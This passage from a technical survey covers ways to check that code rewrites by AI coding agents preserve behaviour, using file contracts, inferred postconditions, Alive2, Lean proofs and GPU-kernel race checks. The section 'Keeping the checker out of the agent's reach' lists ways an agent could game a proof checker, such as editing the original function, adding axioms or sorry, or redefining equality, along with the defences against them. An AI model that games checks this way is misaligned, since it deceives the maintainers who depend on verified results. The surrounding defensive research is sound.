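- **Protected:** the agent must not change it.

The researchers chose 40 maintenance tasks, such as adding a field to a response or changing a calculation, in a company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The same agent attempted each task twice, once with only the request and once with the request and a Boundary Contract. A second agent had written the contracts from prepared notes on the repository, without seeing the expected solutions.

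| Result | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly acceptable changes | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Missing edits | 62 | 34 |
| Serious defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with the required tests | 11 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

Part of the gain probably came from the agent learning from the contract where to look. To test this, Eun and colleagues examined the 21 tasks in which both attempts changed at least one of the same files. Unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9, and strictly acceptable changes rose from 7 to 11. So the contract seems to limit what the agent changes even after it has found the right place, though it may also have helped the agent find the other files in these tasks.

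The pilot covered one repository and one agent, with a single run per condition. Its reviewers judged the changes by reading them, with help from a language model, and did not run the full test suite. The contracts were advisory, so the agent could still edit protected files. Some attempts failed because the contract was too narrow, and Eun and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be able to extend it.

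None of the tasks was specifically about speed, but the method is clearly useful for such tasks because an agent can't weaken a protected test to make its own change pass. A contract about files doesn't replace one about behavior, though, because an agent can break the order of `unique`'s output while editing only the one file it is allowed to change.

### Whether a model can write the contract

Few projects have contracts, so it would help if a language model could infer them from the code. A model can infer a postcondition that is too strong or too weak. For `unique`, "the result is sorted" is too strong, because the old loop violates it. "Every item in the result comes from the argument" is true but too weak, because a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies it.

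Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured whether postconditions were correct and complete for 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if the original method satisfied it in all of the project's tests. They counted it as complete if it also rejected every deliberately broken version of the method, with more than 20 versions per method on average.

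| Model | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 4% |

In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 54% of the failures came from misusing the contract language, which better instructions can partly correct. Another 34% came from requiring something that neither the code nor its documentation supports. Of 50 sampled omissions, 78% were weak conditions on the return value. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the code, its postconditions were complete for 39% of methods under 20 lines but only 8% of those with 40 lines or more.

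These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But people also write incomplete specifications. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of formal specifications and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in automatic translation, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them.

A verifier can catch some of the mistakes. Charalambous and colleagues had three models propose contracts for 51 C programs averaging about 20 lines. They accepted a contract only after a verifier proved that the code satisfied it and that it was strong enough for the caller, so a wrong guess could waste time but could not lead to a false proof. The models succeeded on 36 to 40 of the programs.

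For larger programs, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write contracts for 5,406 functions in 11 Python web applications. A tool called CrossHair then used an SMT solver to look for inputs that violated them. Granberry and colleagues explain which mistakes in a contract this can reveal:

| Mistake in the contract | How it shows up |
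|---|---|
| It admits inputs the function was never meant to handle | CrossHair finds a violation on such an input |
| It demands too much of the result | CrossHair finds a violation on an ordinary input |
| It excludes inputs that callers really use | The check of a caller fails |
| It demands too little of the result | Nothing happens |

The last mistake is the dangerous one for an optimizer, because the contract then accepts a rewrite that drops behavior.

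CrossHair reported violations in 2,113 functions, of which 241 contained real bugs. Most of the others were false alarms, largely because the simulated database could return data that the real one couldn't, so these figures don't give an error rate for the contracts. The model found many more bugs on its own while writing contracts. In total, 1,050 bugs could be reproduced in the real applications, but a researcher who reviewed a sample of 50 without knowing their origin thought 28% were not bugs. Most of these were intended behavior or unreachable in practice. An agent that "corrected" them while optimizing could have broken behavior that somebody wanted.

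Granberry and colleagues asked the model to state what each function is meant to do. A contract that only describes what the code does, by contrast, may inherit bugs already in the code, as *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) mentions. That is acceptable for a pure optimization, since the aim is to keep the behavior as it is.

Other parts of a repository can provide evidence of intent. RepoNorm, the system in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), proposes a convention and then searches the code for supporting cases and counterexamples. In the template library Jinja, for example, several functions that select an item treat empty input the same way. Two of them, `min` and `max`, share a helper function, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

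None of these methods can determine whether the order of `unique`'s output matters, because the old loop satisfies both a contract that fixes the order and one that leaves it open. The completeness check doesn't help either. Zhang and Zhai count a changed version as broken only if it fails the project's existing tests, and the set version passes the only test of `unique`, so a contract without an order clause would not score lower for allowing it. A model can draft both contracts and point out the difference, but somebody who knows the callers has to choose between them.

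### A contract for `unique`

Suppose the maintainer looks at the callers and finds a web page that depends on the order and an import script that passes nested lists. The contract could then read:

```text
Observer   All callers, including code in other repositories.
Inputs     Lists of numbers, strings, and lists of these.
Relation   Equality with the old loop in the results listed below.
Result     A new list with the first occurrence of each item,
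           in the order of the argument.
Errors     None on these inputs.
Argument   The function leaves the list it receives unchanged.
Speed      For long lists of whole numbers or strings, doubling the
           length at most triples the running time.
Licenses   The function may use extra memory in proportion to the
           length of the list. Granted by the maintainer.
```

The speed clause compares two running times on the same machine, so it doesn't depend much on how fast that machine is. When the number of different items doubles, the old loop makes about four times as many comparisons, so it fails the clause. A method that handles each item once takes about twice as long when the number doubles.

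The order clause already rules out `list(set(items))`. Two other candidates are `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` and the guarded version. A third saves memory by reusing the caller's list:

```python
def unique(items):
    seen = set()
    end = 0
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            items[end] = item
            end += 1
    del items[end:]
    return items
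```

It moves each new item toward the front and cuts off the rest. For `[3, 1, 3, 2]` it returns `[3, 1, 2]`, so even a test that checks the order would accept it.

| Clause | `dict.fromkeys` | Reusing the list | Guarded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | correct order | correct order, but not a new list | correct order |
| Errors | `TypeError` on nested lists | `TypeError` on nested lists | none |
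| Argument | unchanged | overwritten | unchanged |
| Speed | meets the limit | meets the limit | meets the limit |

Overwriting the argument can break code far from the function. A caller might detect duplicates with `len(unique(xs)) < len(xs)`. With the old loop and `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, this compares 3 with 4 and is true. The version that reuses the list shortens `xs` before Python evaluates the right-hand side, so the caller compares 3 with 3 and never detects a duplicate.

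Only the guarded version satisfies the whole contract. It is still slow on nested lists, which the speed clause permits, and the project has to keep the old loop. If the maintainer could change the import script to stop passing nested lists, the contract could drop them from the covered inputs, and the one-line `dict.fromkeys` version would be acceptable. In a private repository, the maintainer can search for other callers first. Nobody can see every caller of a published package, so the guarded version's extra code is worth keeping there.

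## Validating and proving the rewrites that agents make

Once `unique` has a contract, someone still has to check that an agent's faster version satisfies it. Researchers have begun to check code from language models with methods stronger than tests, starting with the validators that compiler developers already had.

### Running a compiler's validator on a model's code

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, had GPT-4 vectorize loops, which means rewriting them so that one instruction processes several numbers, here eight. Compilers do this too, but they leave a loop alone if they can't establish that the change is safe. The researchers used 149 loops from the TSVC collection. They ran each rewritten loop on random inputs, compared the resulting arrays with those of the original, and passed the survivors to Alive2:

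| Outcome, with up to 100 attempts per loop | Loops |
|---|---|
| No attempt passed the random tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 refuted it | 37 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 reached no verdict | 31 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 proved it correct | 57 |

Alive2 accepted 38.2% of the loops and refuted almost a third of those that had passed the tests. In one refuted case, the original loop reads `c[i]` only if `b[i]` is not positive. GPT-4's version always reads eight elements of `c` and discards those it doesn't need. The results usually match, but the extra reads can be undefined, for instance if every `b[i]` is positive and the caller passed a `c` that is too short.

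Alive2 proved only 26 loops correct without help and was inconclusive on 82. The researchers settled 51 of those 82 by giving it simpler comparisons, mostly by unrolling the original loop themselves before compiling it.

The researchers also had to tell Alive2 to assume that the arrays never overlap, because it had found a counterexample in which they did. Suppose the loop computes `a[i] = b[i] + 1`, and memory holds nine zeros, with `b` starting at the first and `a` at the second. In the original loop, each iteration after the first reads the value the previous one wrote, so `a` ends up holding 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. The vectorized loop reads eight zeros before it writes anything, so `a` ends up holding eight ones. The researchers also assumed that the number of iterations is a multiple of eight. With ten elements, the vectorized loop in this example would process sixteen and write past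 the end of the array.

The original C function doesn't guarantee either assumption. The 57 proofs justify a replacement only where the callers guarantee both conditions or the program checks them first. The proved loops ran up to 9.4 times as fast as an established compiler's code, so the checks may be worth the time they take. The share of correct loops is weak evidence about current models, since the model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

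The 31 loops without a verdict are a more lasting problem. Discarding such rewrites is safe but wasteful, and *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that limited verification coverage keeps compilers from fully using what models produce. Asking another model to judge the rewrites is riskier. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM, a system that pairs the bounded checker CBMC with a language model as judge. Unlike a solver's proof, a judge's approval doesn't come with stated assumptions that an engineer can examine.

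### Training on the validator's verdicts

If a model rarely writes code that the validator can prove correct, most of a program stays unoptimized. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore used Alive2 while training Qwen-3B, a small model with three billion parameters, to do the work of LLVM's InstCombine. InstCombine is the pass that simplifies short sequences of instructions.

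In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same task, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score for an answer in this case was

*r* = *t*·(1 + *a*·(1 + *m*)) + *b*

Here *t* is 1 if the answer has the required format, *a* is 1 if Alive2 proves the code correct, and *m* is 1 if the code exactly matches InstCombine's. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term, *b*, measures how closely the text resembles InstCombine's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

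| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 to 1 |
| Right format, but no proof | 1 to 2 |
| Proved correct, but different from InstCombine's version | 2 to 3 |
| Identical to InstCombine's version and proved correct | 4 |

A proved answer therefore never scores below an unproved one, however closely the unproved one resembles the right code. The score includes similarity because the untrained model was seldom right, and a simple pass-or-fail score would have given it little to learn from. The researchers also collected the model's early failures along with Alive2's error messages, and trained it to predict those messages and correct its own code.

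This score still rewards imitation. In the last stage, the researchers replaced it with one for speed. An answer earned nothing unless Alive2 proved it correct and it was faster than the input. If it was *u* times as fast, it earned

((*u* − 1)/(*U* − 1))^*γ*

up to a maximum of 1. *U* is the speedup that earns full marks, and *γ* is a number above 1 that favors large gains. With *U* = 3 and *γ* = 2, for example, doubling the speed earns 0.25 and tripling it earns 1. Returning the input unchanged gives *u* = 1 and earns nothing. That rule was necessary, because before training the model gave provably correct answers for 73.2% of 4,386 test functions, but most of these were copies of the input. Only 16.4% of its answers were both correct and different.

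After training, 89.9% were correct and only 1.5% were copies. The resulting code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine. It was faster than InstCombine's code on 20.1% of functions and slower on 22.6%. Taking the faster version of each function gave a 17% improvement over InstCombine alone. These speeds are estimates, calculated like STOKE's by adding up the typical delays of the instructions.

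The success rate probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary programs. Fang and colleagues used short functions for which Alive2 could prove InstCombine's own rewrite correct. In Lopes and colleagues' trial on five real programs, Alive2 could prove only 22% of the rewrites. Training against Alive2 also rewards any incorrect rewrite that Alive2 misses.

In use, the system keeps the original code whenever Alive2 doesn't prove the new version correct, so a model error can lose a speedup but doesn't make the code incorrect. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) also accepts the model's output only if Alive2, run separately from the model, proves it correct, and has the model try again after a failure. Its model was cautious and did not outperform Wyvern, the conventional optimizer it had learned to approximate.

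### When agents write the optimizer's rules

An agent can also write a new rule for the compiler itself, where a mistake is more serious because it can affect every program the compiler builds. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) introduces PeepholeBench, a benchmark of 19 improvements that LLVM's developers had made to InstCombine. Agents had to write each one from the original problem report.

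One report concerned the lowest bit of `4 >> x`. In binary, 4 is 100, so shifting it right by `x` places leaves a 1 at the end only if `x` is 2, and a compiler can replace the lowest-bit calculation with `x == 2`. The human developer generalized this to every power of two and to numbers such as 15 (1111 in binary), for which the lowest bit of `15 >> x` is 1 whenever `x` is less than 4. One agent's rule covered the powers of two but not 15.

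The researchers changed constants, types and flags in the developers' tests to create 18,673 variants. They compiled the variants with each agent's version of LLVM, checked the results with Alive2 and estimated their speed. Each of four models attempted every task three times:

| Model | Passed LLVM's own tests | Correct on all variants and never slower than the input | Also never slower than the human version |
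|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 54% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 47% | 28% |

More runs passed the check on thousands of variants than passed LLVM's few tests, because those tests compare the optimized code with an expected text. In one task, the program adds eight copies of a one-bit number. One-bit arithmetic keeps only the last bit, so the sum is always 0, which is what the agents' rules produced. This better answer failed the test because the expected text contained a longer calculation. The researchers submitted a correction to LLVM, and its developers merged it.

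The most frequent failure was a rule that was too narrow, which affected 9 to 13 tasks depending on the model. Such a rule misses opportunities but does no harm. Other failures were worse:

- **Leaving the old calculation in place.** A rewrite may pay off only if it makes an earlier instruction unnecessary. If other code still uses that instruction's result, the program now does both calculations. Agents forgot or mishandled this condition in 4 to 6 tasks.
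- **Using a license that nobody granted.** The flag `samesign` promises that two numbers have the same sign, in which case signed and unsigned comparisons agree. Without that promise they may not. As a signed number, −1 is less than 1, but the same bits read as an unsigned 8-bit number mean 255. Errors with flags of this sort affected up to 4 tasks per model.
- **Undoing another rule.** One agent's rule turned (*y* + *a*) + 8148 into *y* + (*a* + 8148), and an existing rule turned it back. The compiler could then alternate between the two forever. Each model produced rules that failed to settle in 1 to 3 tasks.

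Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced incorrect results in none of the 19 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash in 4, GPT-5.4 in 5 and GPT-5.4 mini in 7. The human-written rules never gave an incorrect result, but they slowed the code down in 287 of the variants. However, Xu and colleagues checked each rule only on examples. Alive2 covers every input to one variant, but a rule can still be wrong for a constant or a number width that no variant contains.

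### Letting a model fill the gaps in a proof

A proof assistant can prove that a rule holds for numbers of any width, but writing such proofs by hand takes experts a long time. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a tool that prepares most of the proof, leaves the difficult parts to a language model, and has Lean check the result.

The earlier rewrite of `x + 1 > x` to `true`, where overflow produces poison, is a convenient example. Applied to it, Trivet's method works like this:

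1. Trivet states the claim as a Lean theorem, namely that for numbers of any width, the new code refines the old.
2. It finds every operation that can produce undefined behavior or poison, and splits the proof into cases. Here `x` may already be poison, or the addition may overflow.
3. It settles the routine cases itself. In both of these cases the old code returns poison, so the new code may return any value. A prepared lemma completes the proof.
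4. In the remaining case, `x` is an ordinary number and the addition doesn't overflow. Trivet leaves a gap in the proof, where the model has to show that *x* + 1 is greater than *x*.
5. Lean checks the completed proof. If it reports an error, the model gets the message and tries again.

If an addition in the new code could overflow, the model would also have to prove that it never overflows when the old code returns an ordinary value.

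Meanwhile, a second process tries to refute the claim. The model only has to propose a width and some input values, and Trivet turns them into a proof that the rewrite fails there. This rewrite fails at a width of one bit, where a signed number is either 0 or −1 and the bit 1 means −1. When *x* is 0, the sum is therefore −1, which doesn't overflow and isn't greater than 0. The rewrite is valid at every other width, so the earlier check of all 256 eight-bit values could not have revealed this failure.

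Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid rewrites. It proved all the valid ones and refuted all but one of the invalid ones, a loop rewrite that it left undecided. The rewrites it settled include 60 without loops that apply to any width, which Alive2 cannot handle. On 30 valid rewrites with fixed widths, Alive2 proved 20 and timed out on the other 10, all of which Trivet proved.

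Most of Trivet's efficiency comes from preparing the proof in advance. When the model had to write whole proofs itself, it completed 26 fewer. On the cases both approaches solved, the prepared proofs took 75.9% less time and cost 88% less.

An incorrect suggestion from the model can't produce a false verdict as long as Lean's kernel is sound and the Lean definition of LLVM's IR is correct. That definition leaves out `undef`. Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops and needs someone to supply both versions of the code.

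### Code that comes with its proof

Ye and colleagues gave a single agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, a function written in Lean and required it to return a faster version along with a proof that the two versions give equal results on every input. Lean suits this task because it is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A subsequence may skip items but must keep their order. For `[3, 1, 4, 2, 5]` the answer is 3, as in 3, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 5. The original function, translated here into Python, tries both skipping and taking each item:

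```python
def old(items, prev=None):
    if not items:
        return 0
    first, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    best = old(rest, prev)                       # skip the item
    if prev is None or prev < first:
        best = max(best, 1 + old(rest, first))   # take the item
    return best
```

On an increasing list of *n* items this explores 2^*n* combinations, or about a billion for 30 items. The agent's version works backward through the list and fills a table. For each item, the table records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there:

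```python
def query(table, prev):
    return max((length for value, length in table
                if prev is None or prev < value), default=0)

def new(items):
    table = []
    for x in reversed(items):
        table.append((x, 1 + query(table, x)))
    return query(table, None)
```

For the example list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, the table entries are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the largest entry, 3, is the answer. The work now grows with the square of the list's length, and the new version ran about 4,468 times as fast on the researchers' inputs.

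To prove the two equal, one might start with the claim that `new(items)` equals `old(items)` and use induction, assuming the claim for the rest of the list and deriving it for the whole list. This fails because the original calls itself with a previous item, and the claim covers only calls without one. The agent proved a stronger lemma:

`query(table(L), p)` = `old(L, p)` for every list *L* and every previous item *p*, including none

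where `table(L)` is the finished table for *L*. If *L* is empty, both sides are 0. Otherwise, let *x* be its first item and *R* the rest. If *p* is absent or less than *x*, the original returns the larger of `old(R, p)` and 1 + `old(R, x)`. The table has one more entry for *x*, with length 1 + `query(table(R), x)`, so looking up *p* returns the larger of `query(table(R), p)` and that length. By the induction assumption, used once with *p* and once with *x*, the two results agree. If *x* is too small to follow *p*, both versions ignore it.

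The agent produced a faster proved version for 156 of 189 functions in a collection called Verina. The median speedup across all 189 was only 1.12 times, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The largest gains came from replacing loops with formulas, much as a compiler may do with `sum_below`. Verina's functions are written for simplicity rather than speed, so they leave more room for such improvements than carefully tuned code.

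Some of the small speedups may be noise, so the 71 functions that sped up by more than 25% are more convincing evidence. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 500 pairs of identical programs showed an average apparent speedup of 1.12. To reduce this effect, they timed each pair of functions nine times in alternating order.

When a proof fails, the agent doesn't know whether its code is wrong or it just hasn't found a proof that works. It may then settle for a simpler rewrite that runs slower but is easier to prove correct.

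### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the theorem or the original function can satisfy a proof checker without improving anything. Trivet accepts a proof only if the theorem and both versions of the code are unchanged. It also rejects `sorry`, a Lean keyword that leaves a step unproved. Ye and colleagues go further, copying the agent's work into a fresh version of the project and checking it there:

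| What an agent might do | What the checker requires |
|---|---|
| Change the original function to match the new one | All existing code stays identical, byte for byte |
| Add the desired result as an axiom, or use `sorry` | The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Prove one function correct but run different code | No command may substitute other code for a definition |
| Settle a proof step by running compiled code | The kernel checks every step |
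| Change what "equal" means for a type of data | The agent may not add definitions that alter equality |

With these rules in place, an agent gains nothing by storing the expected answers to test inputs. If it knew the inputs used for timing, it could speed up the code for only those inputs, so Ye and colleagues withheld them.

The proof covers the definitions in Lean, but users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime to execute them correctly. The proof also doesn't cover how long the code takes to run, so a proved version of `pick` could still branch on the secret bit.

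### Moving whole programs into Lean

Hardly any widely used software is written in Lean. To test the method on real applications, Ye and colleagues built a system called Aqueduct that translates programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. It uses the original program as the specification:

1. Three agents translate the program independently, each with a different strategy.
2. Other agents write tests, looking for code that no test has reached and for inputs on which the three translations disagree.
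3. An ordinary program, not a model, runs the original and each translation on the same inputs. It compares their output, exit codes and changes to files, and selects the best translation.
4. Agents repair the differences while the collection of tests keeps growing. Some tests stay hidden from them, and a repair counts only if it breaks nothing that worked before.

Across 40 programs, the translations passed 87.68% of 18,642 hidden tests that the originals passed. An agent working alone passed 68.17%. The hardest cases were rare options, malformed input and exact error messages. For the archiver 7-Zip, which handles more than a dozen formats, the pass rate was only 62.74%.

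Some errors go unnoticed during translation. To measure how thorough the generated tests were, the researchers planted 190 small faults in the original programs, and the tests caught 101.

The optimizing agent then worked on 17 of the translated programs, with each translation, including any errors, as the reference. A proof that the optimized version is equivalent to the translation therefore doesn't show that the optimized version is equivalent to the original C or Go program. If the translation rejects a file that 7-Zip accepts, an optimized version proved equivalent to the translation will reject it too.

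One of the agent's 92 proved rewrites resembles the rewrite of `unique`. A program called Cheat removed duplicate titles from a list by deleting any earlier entry with the same title each time it added a new one. For the titles a, b, a, this gives b, a. The agent's version goes through the list once from the end, records the titles it has seen in a set, and produces the entries in the right order. A version that kept the first occurrence of each title would give a, b, and the equality proof would fail even if no test covered the order.

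The rewritten functions were 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications were only 1.12 times as fast, because the rewrites shortened only the time spent in those functions. If the functions had taken 23% of an application's running time, for instance, making them 1.86 times as fast would have made the application about 1.12 times as fast. Of 51 application scenarios, 47 got faster.

The optimized applications still ran at about 15% of the speed of the original programs, up from 13% before optimization, and were faster than the originals in only 3 of the 51 scenarios. Lean manages memory automatically by counting references to each piece of data, while the originals can control memory layout and use specialized instructions directly. The agent rewrote individual functions and left the rest of each application, including input and output, unchanged.

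A proof of part of a program doesn't justify replacing a working C version with one that is almost seven times slower. The experiment is better evidence that agents can find and prove optimizations in realistic code than that the resulting programs are ready to use. Ye and colleagues suggest a more direct approach for Rust, using Aeneas, an existing tool that translates part of the language into Lean. An agent could optimize the Rust code and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal. Users would run the Rust program at full speed, but they would have to trust Aeneas's translation.

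### Files, networks and parallel work

The equality theorem covers functions that compute a result from their arguments. Ye and colleagues excluded functions that read files or use a network, because Lean's logic doesn't define what those operations do. They describe a way to include such functions but have not tried it. It would treat each function as a calculation that receives responses and issues requests, and require the new version to issue the same requests whenever it receives the same responses. Somebody would still have to decide whether the new version may combine two writes into one.

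Concurrent programs need a different kind of check. In a fast GPU kernel, one group of threads may load data while specialized hardware multiplies matrices in the background and another group copies out the results. If the copying code doesn't wait for the multiplication to finish, the output depends on which happens first. The kernel may pass a test thousands of times because the multiplication usually finishes before the copying starts.

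*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) checks such kernels for every possible order of events. It first establishes that the program's waits impose the same ordering however the threads are scheduled. It then looks for two accesses to the same memory, at least one of them a write, that could happen in either order. If there are none, the output depends only on the inputs, and the tool can compare it with the output of a reference program.

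SentryWard verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations written by experts, compilers and AI agents, and flagged 64 for possible errors. The findings led to corrections in four widely used GPU projects, including CUTLASS and vLLM. A successful check typically took about 15 seconds.

SentryWard needs fixed array sizes and can't handle kernels whose sequence of steps depends on the data. It also treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so it may accept a kernel that rounds differently, much as if every addition had the `reassoc` flag.

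The same analysis can make kernels faster. A programmer who isn't sure a wait is necessary will usually leave it in, but SentryWard can check whether the kernel stays correct without it. Wu and colleagues used it to remove waits and other synchronization from 83 of 95 kernels, which reduced their running time by up to 15%.
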